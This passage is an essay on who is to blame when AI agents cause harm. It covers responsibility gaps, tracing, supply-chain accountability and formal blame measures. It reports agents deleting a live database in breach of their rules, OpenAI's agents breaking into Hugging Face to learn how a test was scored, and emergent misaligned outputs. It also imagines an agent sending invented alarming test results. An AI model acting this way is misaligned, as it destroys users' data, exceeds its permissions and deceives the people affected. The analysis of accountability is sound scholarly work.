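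Ferguson also claimed that when companies had described a system as out of control, audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. That does not fit the two best-documented cases, since nobody told PocketOS's agent to delete the database or OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Brinsa makes the point better, noting that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but used only the access people had given it. Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, though his agency reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic within days of them.

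California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Lansing's *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (2026), the complaint treats the "rogue" agent as a self-serving science-fiction story that lets OpenAI disclaim responsibility for preventable harm.

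*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), published the same month, makes the fullest argument against the word. Singhal borrows an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. An engineer who wants drivers to slow down can build a speed bump, which keeps slowing them after the engineer has left. Training similarly builds human judgement into a model. The model's conduct depends on the people who produced its data, ranked its outputs and wrote its guiding principles, while others set the test thresholds at which the developer adds safeguards. Singhal's "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its makers have installed a conscience in the model.

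On this account, a model is "rogue" when it crosses a line that people drew. The Hugging Face intrusion was a scandal, but OpenAI had asked its agents to break into software, and the same act against the assigned target would have been a success. Singhal wants incident reports to state who decided, and complains that California's reporting law makes this easy to avoid. The law counts a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident, but its definition leaves out whoever prompted or configured the model.

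Singhal is right about incident reports, but tracing a model's judgement back to its sources is harder than the paper suggests. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure computer code, and the model's answers to unrelated questions then included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The people who wrote that code need not have held that view. Singhal concedes that training can produce behaviour none of the contributors anticipated, and would hold people to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. That is sensible, but it relies on the ordinary conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, and most of the people whose writing shaped the model had neither.

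Treating the agent as a mere tool may also leave a prosecutor with nobody to charge. The main US hacking law requires intent, but the agent may be incapable of the kind of intent the law means, and it is possible that no person intended the break-in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (reported by Stanciuc, 2026, in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

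## Is anyone to blame for an action nobody foresaw?

Philosophers have argued over the moral version of Weil's legal problem for more than twenty years. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. Most writers now use "responsibility gap" to mean a case in which blame seems called for but no person meets the conditions for it.

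### The argument for a gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer hands control of a machine to its operator by explaining in the instructions what it will do. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not set the lifts to do that, since the system has changed its own settings since installation. The building's staff only switched it on. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

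1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers of a learning system can neither control nor foresee what it does once it is at work.
3. Its operators can't either, because it acts too fast for them to supervise, or on information they don't have.
4. The system itself is not a fit target for blame.
5. So when such a system does harm, there may be nobody to blame.

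Matthias says little about the fourth premise, but the doubts about resenting or punishing a machine support it for today's agents. He wants law and moral practice to change rather than have people give up learning machines, which he thinks society needs for work such as medical diagnosis and traffic control.

His main reason for the second premise is that the machines keep learning while they work. That fits today's coding agents badly. The weights of the model behind PocketOS's agent did not change during the session in which it destroyed the database. But two of his other reasons do apply. Nobody can work out how a neural network will behave from its weights, so its makers have to find out by testing it. The system's behaviour also depends heavily on what it encounters, which in PocketOS's case included a powerful token in an unrelated file.

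Sparrow's main argument in *Killer Robots* reaches a similar conclusion by considering who might be blamed. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for a threat, but may have calculated that guarding them as prisoners would be too great a burden. If its programmers warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. And if the aircraft really makes its own choices, Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

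The commander is the next candidate. An officer who orders artillery to fire is responsible for shells that land off target, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow would treat a merely unpredictable weapon the same way. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair he thinks it is to hold the officer responsible for its choices. That leaves the machine, which nobody can punish. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but does not understand enough to be held responsible for a killing. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

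Sparrow's concession about artillery matters here because an agent that deletes the wrong volume looks much more like a stray shell than like the aircraft that decided against taking prisoners. So on his own view, whoever set the agent to work may well be responsible for the loss.

### What goes missing

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher distinguishes two things a victim might want. One is compensation, which a legislature can provide by making somebody pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. The other is to see a guilty person punished, which money doesn't provide.

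Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms, even when doing so left them worse off. They tended to match the punishment to what the offender deserved, even when they said they cared more about deterrence. After the 2008 financial crisis, fines on banks left many people unsatisfied because they wanted individual bankers punished. Danaher expects robots to produce more of this frustration, because people will look for someone who deserves punishment and often there will be no such person. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

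Danaher's gap is wide partly because he thinks retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. An ordinary careless mistake would leave the gap open, even though it deserves some criticism. He also considers the objection that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so it isn't clear what is missing. He replies that the unmet desire to punish is dangerous in itself, because people may pick a scapegoat or lose respect for the courts and take matters into their own hands. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, people in a nearby city threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, though some of them may only have wanted the vans off their streets.

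Danaher also warns that manufacturers might make their machines seem human on purpose, so that people blame the machine instead of the company.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own part in what happened. In the invented case, the receptionist can't tell the dog owner why nobody is expecting her dog, and the software firm may not be able to tell her much more. A public accountability gap is the same problem in government. In some US states, private contractors could not or would not explain why their software had made mistakes about welfare benefits. An active responsibility gap exists when people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or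 lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

An example of that last gap is an engineer who creates an account-wide token because it is quicker, and who thinks of agent safety as somebody else's job. This gap is probably the most common of the four in the recorded incidents. It is also nearly the opposite of the one Matthias described, because someone who neglects a duty they could have met is usually to blame.

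### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Whether the argument for a responsibility gap works depends on what a person must foresee to be blamed. A firm may know that its agent will eventually delete live data but not know which volume or when. The firm then foresees the kind of harm but not the particular instance.

Suppose an AI agent destroys live data in one out of every 10,000 sessions, and a firm runs 50,000 sessions a year. The firm should expect about five losses a year. If the sessions are independent, its chance of having no losses in a year is less than one in a hundred. But no engineer could say beforehand which sessions will go wrong.

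Matthias considered this point and dismissed it in a footnote. He wrote that a maker might know that 97 per cent of its lifts run within one per cent of their best performance, but that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. This seems too quick, because a driver who speeds through red lights does not know whom he will hit, and nobody excuses him for that. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it may be the main one when an agent has a well-known fault.

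If the kind of harm is described broadly enough, anyone could have foreseen it. Everyone knows that something might go wrong with any tool, and if that were enough for blame, nobody would ever have an excuse. A sensible test is whether someone could have used the description to decide what to do. "Agents whose tokens allow deletion sometimes delete live data" is specific enough to act on, by issuing a narrower token and keeping a separate backup. Given only "Agents sometimes behave strangely," a person could do little except watch everything or not use agents at all. Courts face a similar problem when they decide how precisely a defendant had to foresee an injury.

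### Finding someone to blame after all

The oldest reply is that a person can be to blame for a harm without having control at the moment it happens. A drunk driver may be unable to stop in time, but he is to blame because he could have decided not to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing, since it follows the blame back to an earlier choice. Applied to agents, it requires only that the deployer had control over the decision to run the agent with that token, even if they had none over the deletion itself.

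Manuel Vargas exposed a weakness of tracing in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). His character Jeff deliberately becomes obnoxious as a teenager to make himself popular. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off some employees with great cruelty, which by then comes naturally to him. His cruelty can be traced only to a choice he made at fifteen, without any thought of layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Triumph of Tracing* (2009) that the boy could have foreseen treating some people badly at some time, and that this was enough. So tracing, too, depends on foreseeing a kind of harm, and whether a deployer is to blame for lost data depends on whether they could have foreseen that kind of harm when granting access.

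Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues against the premise that operators lack control. He counts someone as controlling an outcome if they could give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if they gave it, and in none if they didn't. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon on patrol doesn't control whether it bombs a particular convoy, because in a similar situation it might have bombed something else or nothing. But she does control whether there is a weapon on patrol that might bomb something, which Himmelreich calls controlling the risk.

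He supports this with an example. A killer switches on a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer has no control over which victim dies, but nobody would think that he is therefore not responsible.

Unlike the killer, most people who deploy agents don't want anyone dead. Himmelreich responds with the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers out to an injured climber, knowing the danger. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew and how carefully she chose. Himmelreich has therefore shown that someone must answer for the risk, but not that anyone is to blame. He also leaves open how unlikely a result can be and still count as part of the risk that a person controlled.

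On Himmelreich's view, two firms that carelessly give their agents the same kind of token control the same risk, so they are equally responsible even if only one loses its customers' data. Many people would blame the unlucky firm more. Himmelreich can reply that luck explains the difference in how people react, and that the other firm deserves more criticism than it gets.

Danaher considers a stronger proposal, under which senior managers would answer for their company's robots as officers answer for their troops. He thinks it might work if everyone knew the rule in advance. But such a rule can punish people who don't deserve it. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities his troops had committed in the Philippines, although he may not have known about them because communications had broken down.

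Daniel Tigard rejects the conclusion outright in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that takes several forms. People can ask where a harm came from, demand an explanation, or hold someone to account, and they can adapt these responses to new technology. After a deletion, the clinics can indeed demand answers from the firm and insist that somebody correct the agent, which helps close the accountability gaps. But Matthias was asking whether anyone deserves blame, and correcting the software does not answer that question.

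### Does a gap need filling?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks defenders of the responsibility-gap argument to say when a gap would occur. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted its movements, but she is plainly to blame because she was careless. So a gap can occur only when everyone has been careful. But if an ordinary machine injures someone despite everyone's care, nobody is to blame either. Königs challenges the defenders to name conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

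In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared robots to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is still in dispute. They are right that the standard is unsettled. That makes it hard to tell who was careless, but it doesn't mean that nobody was.

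Königs also doubts that a responsibility gap would matter much if one did occur. One fear is that a gap would encourage people to take risks with other people's safety. It should not do so if it occurs only when everyone has taken care. In practice it might, because a careless firm can claim to have been careful, and agents' logs are so patchy that an outsider may be unable to disprove the claim.

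Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that indifference to a responsibility gap makes no sense, just as a calamity that bothers nobody is not a calamity. This dispute is mostly about a word, since Königs says that if a gap must by definition be a problem, he would say there are no gaps. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, has since gone further than Königs and argued that some gaps are welcome, because some decisions wrong somebody whichever way they go and leaving them to a machine can spare a person the burden. That argument might apply to a hospital choosing who gets the last ventilator, but it hardly applies to clearing out old storage.

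Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They think that some harms from autonomous machines are blameless, and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. In their view, people should worry instead about control gaps, which exist when a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp's later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), divides the old concept into gaps in knowledge and misalignments of control.

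Focusing on control gaps is practical because people can look for them before anything goes wrong. A firm can measure how often its agent attempts a deletion it shouldn't, and check whether anything would stop it. Related work on "meaningful human control" is about what would keep such systems answerable to human reasons. But finding a control gap doesn't settle whom an injured person should blame, and somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

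### Owing something without being at fault

A person can owe something for a harm that was not their fault. In *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and people would think there was something wrong with him if he didn't. Königs distinguishes blame from what he calls moral liability for damages, a moral duty to compensate someone, whether or not the law requires it. If you knock over a neighbour's vase because a dog startled you, you may well owe her a replacement even though she has no reason to resent you.

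Trystan Goetze applies this thought to computing in *Mind the Gap* (2022). He accepts that software professionals may be blameless for what an autonomous system does, but argues they must still take responsibility for it because they are morally entangled with it. Parents are in a similar position when their child breaks a window. They apologise and pay for the glass, even if they have brought the child up well, because being that child's parents is part of who they are. Goetze thinks a professional's role ties them to the systems they design in much the same way.

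This gives a surprised developer a way to respond other than denying blame. It is less clear who else should respond this way. The veterinary software firm sells its service under its own name, so it seems closely enough tied to its agent to owe the clinics an apology. The employee who typed one sentence about old storage probably isn't tied closely enough to owe one. Entanglement also doesn't determine how much anyone should pay.

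Maximilian Kiener, in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), proposes that people can take responsibility by saying that they do, much as they give consent. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had suggested earlier that a commander could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Kiener rejects that version because he thinks people can make themselves answerable for a harm, before or after it happens, but cannot make themselves deserve punishment for it. That seems right, since a man who volunteers to go to prison for his brother's burglary is still not guilty of it.

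This kind of answerability helps only if someone comes forward and can be found, and the owner of the matplotlib agent stayed anonymous. A company could also announce that it takes full responsibility, answer a few questions and pay nothing. Kiener's proposal works best where somebody already owes an explanation, as Goetze holds, and the announcement tells the injured person whom to ask.

### A familiar deletion and an act without precedent

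Suppose the clinics lose their records in December 2026, after the deletions at Replit and PocketOS have been in the news. The firm's engineer could not have known that the agent would choose the volume `bookings-old`, but she could easily have known that agents with broad access sometimes delete live data, and the host offered a narrower token. So it is false that nobody could foresee the harm or had control over it, at the level of detail that would have helped her prevent it. There is no responsibility gap here, because she and the firm are to blame for running a known risk without an obvious precaution, unless they had a good reason to use the broader token.

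If the firm had used the narrow token and kept a separate backup, and had still lost the records through a hidden fault at the host, it might be blameless. The loss would be an ordinary accident, and the firm's excuse would not depend on the agent's independence.

Now suppose the firm asks an agent to reduce the number of missed appointments. The agent finds that worried owners nearly always turn up, so it messages hundreds of owners to say that their pet's test results look serious, though it has invented the results. Suppose too that no agent has done this before, and that nothing in the developer's tests suggested that one might.

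Nobody foresaw that the agent would frighten pet owners. But many people knew that agents sometimes pursue a target by means nobody wanted, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. That general risk already suggests an easy precaution, which is to let the agent send only reminders whose wording a person has approved. If the firm didn't take that precaution, its failure can be traced to a careless choice, even though the agent's action was new.

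The argument for a gap is strongest if the firm did take that precaution. Say that the agent had two approved messages, one announcing that test results were ready and one asking the owner to call urgently, and it sent both to healthy animals' owners. Each message was harmless alone, and a careful person could have missed what they would mean together. Here the replies come apart:

| Reply | What it denies | Familiar deletion | New act despite precautions |
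|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | That blame needs control at the moment of harm | Works, because the firm chose the broad token | Fails, because the earlier choice was not careless |
| Himmelreich | That operators lack control | Works, and the carelessness adds blame | Gives the firm a duty to explain, without blame |
| Tigard | That there is a gap at all | Works, but adds little | Works only if explanation and correction are enough |
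| Königs | That autonomy excuses anyone, and that a gap would matter | Works, because the firm was careless | Works if the firm can show that it took care |
| Hindriks and Veluwenkamp | That there is a gap in blame | Works, because the risk was unacceptable | Depends on whether the remaining risk was acceptable |
| Goetze | That blameless people owe nothing | Adds little to the blame | Works for the people who built the agent, and perhaps for the firm |
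| Kiener | That nobody can fill a gap by choice | Adds little to the blame | Works if somebody comes forward |

In the last case, probably nobody is to blame, but the frightened owners are still owed an explanation and an apology. Once the firm publishes what happened, the next company to let an agent combine messages freely cannot use the same excuse, because it can foresee this kind of harm and knows how to prevent it. If the firm keeps the episode quiet, other companies may still be honestly surprised by similar harm, but the firm itself can no longer claim that it was unforeseeable.

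## How is blame divided when many parties each contributed?

The firm and its engineer are to blame for the deletion of the clinics' records, but the framework's makers and the cloud host may share the blame, since they could also have prevented it. When several parties each fail to take a step that would have saved the records, it isn't obvious how much blame each deserves, or whether blame comes in amounts at all.

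Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). A common answer is to blame whoever is at the top, but this can turn into a ritual, as when President Kennedy took responsibility for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and his approval rating rose. Blaming everyone equally is no better, because it treats an official who argued against a plan the same as one who pushed it through. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person had done and could have known.

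With agents, often no single party is in charge of all the others. Four companies had a part in PocketOS's loss, for example, and none had authority over the rest. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes a similar situation with automated cars, whose parts and software often come from scattered networks with no clear hierarchy. That makes it hard to say in advance whose senior managers would answer for a robot under the proposal Danaher considered.

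### From many hands to supply chains

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its programmers had made mistakes, its designers had left out the hardware locks that protected patients on an earlier model, and hospital staff had grown used to its frequent error messages.

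Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, the first of which was the problem of many hands. The second was that developers called their errors "bugs", as if they were a natural hazard. The third was that once people had blamed a computer, they tended to stop looking for a responsible human, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth was that companies claimed strong ownership rights over their software but used licence terms to deny liability for what it did.

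*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, updated the list for machine learning. A company often builds its product on a model that another company trained, and many people have already contributed to that model. The maker designed it for general use, while the buyer has a particular use in mind. If the model fails in that use, the maker may have said too little about what it was for, or the buyer may have expected too much of it.

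Developers also have a better excuse for errors than they had in 1996. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy in tests. If it misses a tumour while still meeting that figure, its developers can say they always expected some errors. If its accuracy drops, they can call the drop a bug. The maker of an agent that destroys data in one session out of 10,000 could argue the same way. But people choose what error rate is acceptable, and which errors count as unavoidable changes as tools improve. Railway added a delay to its API within days, so other cloud hosts would struggle to call instant deletion unavoidable.

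The Therac-25's makers built a machine and delivered it. Many AI products instead depend on services that several companies keep running at once, with data passing between them, as Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. A company may know its direct suppliers and customers but little about anyone beyond them, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. A Jotwell review of their paper points out that most proposed rules are based on the assumption that one company has enough control to answer for the system, but often none does.

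Knowledge of risks can also fail to pass between companies in the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of this to commercial confidentiality, and adds that some risks appear only when several companies' products interact, so no supplier could have warned anyone about them. Even basic information about who supplies whom is incomplete, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have done relatively little to document these relationships.

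### Floridi's proposal to hold everyone responsible

When it is hard to find out who contributed what, one option is to assign responsibility without dividing it. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes giving full moral responsibility, by default, to everyone and everything that causally contributed to a harm, whatever they intended.

Floridi has in mind harms from actions that are harmless on their own, like the two approved messages that together frightened the owners of healthy pets. An ethics that looks only at intentions would find nothing wrong with what anyone did, even though the owners were harmed. Floridi thinks ethics can concern the person who acts, the action, or those affected by it, and here he is concerned with those affected. He wants the people in the network to change what they do until the network stops producing harm.

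Floridi's rule gives full responsibility to every contributor, however small its part. He models it on the training of a neural network, in which an error at the output leads to adjustments all the way back through the network. The comparison is loose, because training adjusts each connection according to how much it affects the error.

The main objection to Floridi's rule is that it separates blame from fault. Cooper and colleagues follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty. Under Floridi's rule, the employee who named the volume `bookings-old` two years earlier is by default as responsible as the engineer who issued the account-wide token. Floridi allows exceptions, but the natural reason to excuse that employee is that there was nothing wrong with the name at the time, and that reason depends on fault. His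 rule makes more sense as a duty to help put things right, like the one Goetze gives to blameless professionals, than as an account of who deserves criticism.

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* objects that calling responsibility distributed doesn't tell anyone how to distribute it. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages on Twitter in 2016, one analysis mainly blamed its designers, its developers and those who released it. The paper finds no reason why the people who had been talking to Tay should be much less responsible.

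### Trying to calculate it

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed measuring a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. Under their approach, a party can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it. In an election won 11–0, for example, no single vote made a difference, but if five other voters switched sides, one more switch would change the winner, so each voter scores 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

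Suppose that any one of four safeguards would have saved the clinics' records:

- a token limited to test storage, which the engineer could have issued
- a block on forced deletions, which the framework authors could have built in
- a 48-hour delay at the cloud host
- a lock on the live volume, which the firm's operations manager could have switched on

All four were missing. If the engineer had issued the narrower token, the records would have survived with nothing else changed, so k is 0 and her omission scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1. By the same reasoning, each of the other three also scores 1, so the scores add up to 4.

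Suppose instead that two firms' agents have access to the volume, and both send a command to delete it at the same moment. Either command alone would delete it. Stopping one agent would have saved the records only if someone had also stopped the other, so k is 1 and each agent's command scores 1/2.

| Case | k | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four missing safeguards, any one of which was enough | 0 | 1 | 4 |
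| Two simultaneous commands, either of which was enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Election won 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Election won 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The two commands' scores add up to 1 by coincidence, as the elections show. To get percentages, someone could divide each of the four safeguard scores by 4 and give everyone 25 per cent, but the shares would depend on how they listed the omissions. If the host had also failed to label its deletion tool as destructive, and the label alone would have prevented the loss, there would be five omissions and the host's share would rise to 40 per cent. Counting both of its failures as one "lax deletion policy" would bring its share back to 25 per cent.

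In the case of the two commands, each firm scores 1/2 instead of 1 only because the other firm was careless too, which is a strange excuse. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American courts often reject it. If one command arrives just before the other, the later one scores 0, even though the firm behind it took the same risk.

The score also doesn't reflect how much each party did. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can hold 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a score of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because removing either load would have kept the porch standing. They suggest weighting the score by the size of the load, but here the weights cancel out and both people still score 1.

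*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado had people play a triangle-counting game in groups. It reports that Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple test of whether each player had made a difference. But Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and the other options they had, and they concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

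### Adding knowledge and cost

Chockler and Halpern came closer to measuring blame by averaging the responsibility score over the situations a person thought possible beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This agrees with Himmelreich's view of the lucky and the unlucky firm.

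Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) go further in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They compare what a person did with each thing the person could have done instead, and score each comparison as:

d × (N − c) / N

Here d is how much more likely the harm was under the person's action than under the alternative. The extra cost of the alternative is c, or zero if the alternative cost less. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and it sets how far cost can excuse someone. The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest score among the alternatives.

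As an invented example, suppose an account-wide token carried a 20 per cent chance of losing live data within a year, and a narrower one a 1 per cent chance, so d is 0.19. If the narrower token took 1 more unit of effort and N is 100, the engineer's score is 0.19 × 99/100, or about 0.19. Suppose the model developer could also have cut the chance from 20 to 15 per cent through further training, with 60 units of effort. Its score is 0.05 × 40/100, or 0.02. Most people would probably agree that the engineer was more at fault. But if N is 1,000, the developer's score more than doubles, to about 0.05, and the formula doesn't determine which N is right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation.

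Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not lower a person's blame score because of culpable ignorance. If a doctor never reads the warnings that come with a drug and a patient dies, they would calculate the score from the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the warnings.

What each party should have believed about the others matters just as much. In the example of the four missing safeguards, each party's omission matters only if the other three safeguards are also missing. If each party thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that any other given safeguard is missing, it will put the probability of all three being missing at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Every party's d is then close to zero, even though the records were lost. If each party should have put the chance at nine in ten, d rises to about 0.73. Cobbe and colleagues' accountability horizon is therefore a serious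 problem for the calculation, because a company often can't see what its suppliers' suppliers have left out.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found a similar problem with fishermen who empty a lake. Each fisherman rightly expects the others to overfish, so each gets a low blame score, although together they caused the collapse. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) therefore score the group first, based on how easily its members could have coordinated. A group of fishermen with no common language would score low. The companies behind an agent would probably score fairly high, since they could agree that hosts will label every deletion tool and that frameworks will always ask for confirmation when they find the label.

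Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's score using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The parties are treated as joining an effort to prevent the loss one at a time, and each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order. If costs are ignored, the first party to join in the four-safeguard case prevents the loss alone. Each party is first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 1/4. With the two commands, the loss is prevented only when the second firm joins. Each firm is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

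These are real shares, but they add up to the group's total blame because Friedenberg and Halpern require them to. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that group blame can't always be divided. Similarly, nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from the carrots, because the flavour comes from how the ingredients combine.

### Why duties matter

A more basic problem with these methods is that they count anyone who could have prevented the harm. Suppose a gardener forgets to water some plants and they die. His neighbour was out with a hose, could see the plants wilting, and could also have saved them by watering them. The neighbour knew as much as the gardener and could have acted as easily, so the formulas give both people the same score. But the gardener is the one to blame, because watering the plants was his job.

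Causal scores therefore can't produce shares of blame until someone has decided what each party owed to whom. In the clinics' case, issuing safe credentials was part of the engineer's job and protecting live data was part of the operations manager's. The host's duty is less clear, but a host that already delays deletions made through its dashboard, as Railway did, has recognised the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. These criteria are sensible for companies that have chosen to take part in a supply chain, but applied more widely they would also hold the neighbour with the hose responsible.

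With duties settled, the total of 4 looks less like a mistake. If two people rob a shop together, each is wholly to blame for the robbery. Compensation is different because the shopkeeper lost a definite sum, and courts have their own rules for deciding how much of it each robber pays. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests assigning different kinds of consequence to different parties instead of dividing one quantity into shares. For example, the company that designed a weapon might pay the victims, while the commander who used it loses a promotion. After the deletion, the firm might owe the clinics money and an apology, the host might owe its customers a safer API, and the engineer might owe her colleagues an explanation.

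### When agents hand work to other agents

Dividing blame this way requires knowing who did what. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan describes systems in which a coordinating agent receives a request, splits it into smaller tasks and passes them to specialist agents, often from other companies. The coordinator picks the specialists as it works, so no person chose that combination.

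Suppose the veterinary firm's agent passes the storage clean-up to a second company's agent, which manages cloud servers. That agent asks a third company's agent which volumes are idle. The third agent checks when anyone last changed each volume's settings and reports that `bookings-old` has been idle for two years. The second agent treats every idle volume as disposable, so it deletes `bookings-old`. The loss came from a mismatch between two definitions of "idle", so each agent might still have passed any test its own makers gave it.

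The firm's log would show a request to clear out storage and a reply that the job was done. The second company's log might include the list of idle volumes, but not how the third company's agent had compiled it. The third company might have kept no log, or might refuse to share it by claiming it was a trade secret, as Cooper and colleagues say vendors already do with outside auditors. The host would have a record of a valid token. An investigator couldn't work out k from these records, because nobody could tell what had depended on what. Even OpenAI, with every agent on its own systems, took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack.

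Srinivasan wants the law to require a record at every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also wants each agent to have an identity that others can verify, because even a perfect log is little use if nobody can connect the agent in it to a company. Much of the technology exists, but in her view the law still needs to require its use. The OpenTelemetry project has published a common format for tracing agents' actions and tool calls, and NIST, the US standards agency, announced work on agent identity in February 2026. She also suggests presuming that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer can show otherwise, which would give it a good reason to keep records.

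Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records detailed enough to calculate each party's responsibility. Provenance here means a continuous record of how each component, and the company behind it, influenced what happened. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if that party's decisions had been neutral. The contribution counts only if someone in that role could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The shares must add up to 1, and any share not assigned to the individual parties goes to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

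That total of 1 is a stipulation, much like Friedenberg and Halpern's. In the four-safeguard case, each party's contribution could again be 1, so somebody would have to scale them down. The definition makes the parties' shares proportional to their contributions but doesn't specify how much to leave for the institutions. It also treats foreseeability as yes-or-no, so a company that knew about a danger gets no more blame than one that merely should have known.

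Hu and colleagues also tested monitors that read the early part of an agent's run and estimate whether it will fail. On four benchmarks, the monitors did much better than chance. Their warnings could help to stop a run before it deletes something. But a risk score does not establish who caused a failure, and Hu and colleagues accept that people have to make that judgement. In one web-browsing example, a monitor marked a run as risky because of a badly aimed search query. Hu and colleagues themselves traced the query to the developer of one of the agent's skills, who had not set limits on what it should retrieve.

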